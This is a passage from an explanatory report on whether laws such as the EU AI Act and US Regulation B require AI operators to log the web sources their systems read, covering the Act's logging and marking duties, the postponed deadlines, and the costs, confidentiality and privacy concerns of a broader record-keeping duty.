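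A missing credential therefore proves very little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using credentials alongside logs and other safeguards.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires automatic logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many tools for screening job applicants or assessing credit, and AI safety components in some regulated products. A general chatbot that looks up the minimum wage would normally not be classed as high-risk.

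Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these logs should help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the supplier and the organisation using the system monitor how it works.

Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes. Article 19 sets the same minimum for suppliers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. If the clinic's assistant counted as high-risk, the clinic would still have had to hold the log of the March summary when the June complaint arrived, but it could have deleted the log before a complaint in October.

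Article 50 applies more broadly. It requires suppliers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial, with some exceptions. A voluntary code covers how to do this, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. A Content Credential can carry the mark, but the mark only identifies the text as AI-generated. It would look the same whether a summary was based on the right guideline or the wrong one.

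The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed several of these duties:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Marking output from systems first sold on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking output from systems already on the market before then | 2 December 2026 |
| Logs for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

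Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The logging duties do not apply yet. When they do, high-risk systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the amendments did not delay Article 50's other duties, such as those on deepfakes.

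### Whether the logs must name sources

Article 12 expressly requires a record of an outside source for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a program that compares faces from a street camera with a police watchlist. The system's log must include the reference database it checked, the start and end of each use, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

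Even this rule does not mention the database's version. Suppose police remove a man from the watchlist at noon and the system flags him at 12:05. A log that contains only the watchlist's name cannot show whether the system used an old copy.

For other high-risk systems, the Act's wording leaves unclear whether input data must be logged. According to SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, the Act defines "input data" as data provided to a system, or directly acquired by it, on which the system bases its output. A web page that a recruitment tool fetches seems to fit this definition, but the general logging rule refers to relevant "events" and does not mention input data.

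A regulator could argue that nobody can identify the risk from a false page unless the log shows that the tool read it. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, similarly recommends logs that let a developer find the inputs behind unwanted behaviour. A company could reply that lawmakers required a record of the database only for biometric systems. The company's reading fits the text better, so Article 12 may not guarantee a usable record of web sources.

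The July amendments also let the EU's AI Office order some companies to keep data the office needs to check compliance. This power covers certain systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. An order could preserve a company's existing logs, but not a web page that nobody had saved.

US credit law imposes a clearer duty. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep the written or recorded information they used to evaluate a consumer's application. Golaszewski and colleagues give the retention period as 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum. If a lender's AI system reads a web page about an applicant's employer and uses it in the assessment, the rule appears to cover that text, but it does not require a hash, a retrieval time or a list of the pages the system read but did not use.

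### The case for a legal duty, and the case against

The best argument for mandatory source records is that an operator must save a page before anyone knows it will matter. A rejected job applicant cannot later save the page as it was when it misled a recruitment tool. The employer could have saved it, but the saved page might be evidence against the employer, so voluntary record-keeping is least reliable when the applicant most needs it. The platforms' poor performance on labels is another reason to doubt voluntary promises.

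The most common objection is cost. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because late technical standards threatened to raise the cost of complying. Storing the passages a model read is cheap, but software changes, security and staff to answer requests would cost far more, especially for a small company.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem. A list of the pages an investment bank's research agent read could reveal a planned takeover, and a law firm's could reveal a client's defence. The law could let companies keep these records private unless a regulator or court needed them, but someone who stole them would still learn a great deal.

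Keeping source records also conflicts with data protection, because they may contain users' questions and pages about other people. EU law generally requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A duty to store all source records for years would create a new privacy risk for the people it was meant to protect.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this harm. For decisions about jobs, credit or public benefits, the law could require operators to keep the passages the model read, with their addresses, retrieval times and hashes, until the deadline for challenging the decision has passed. Low-stakes answers, such as restaurant recommendations, would not need this rule.
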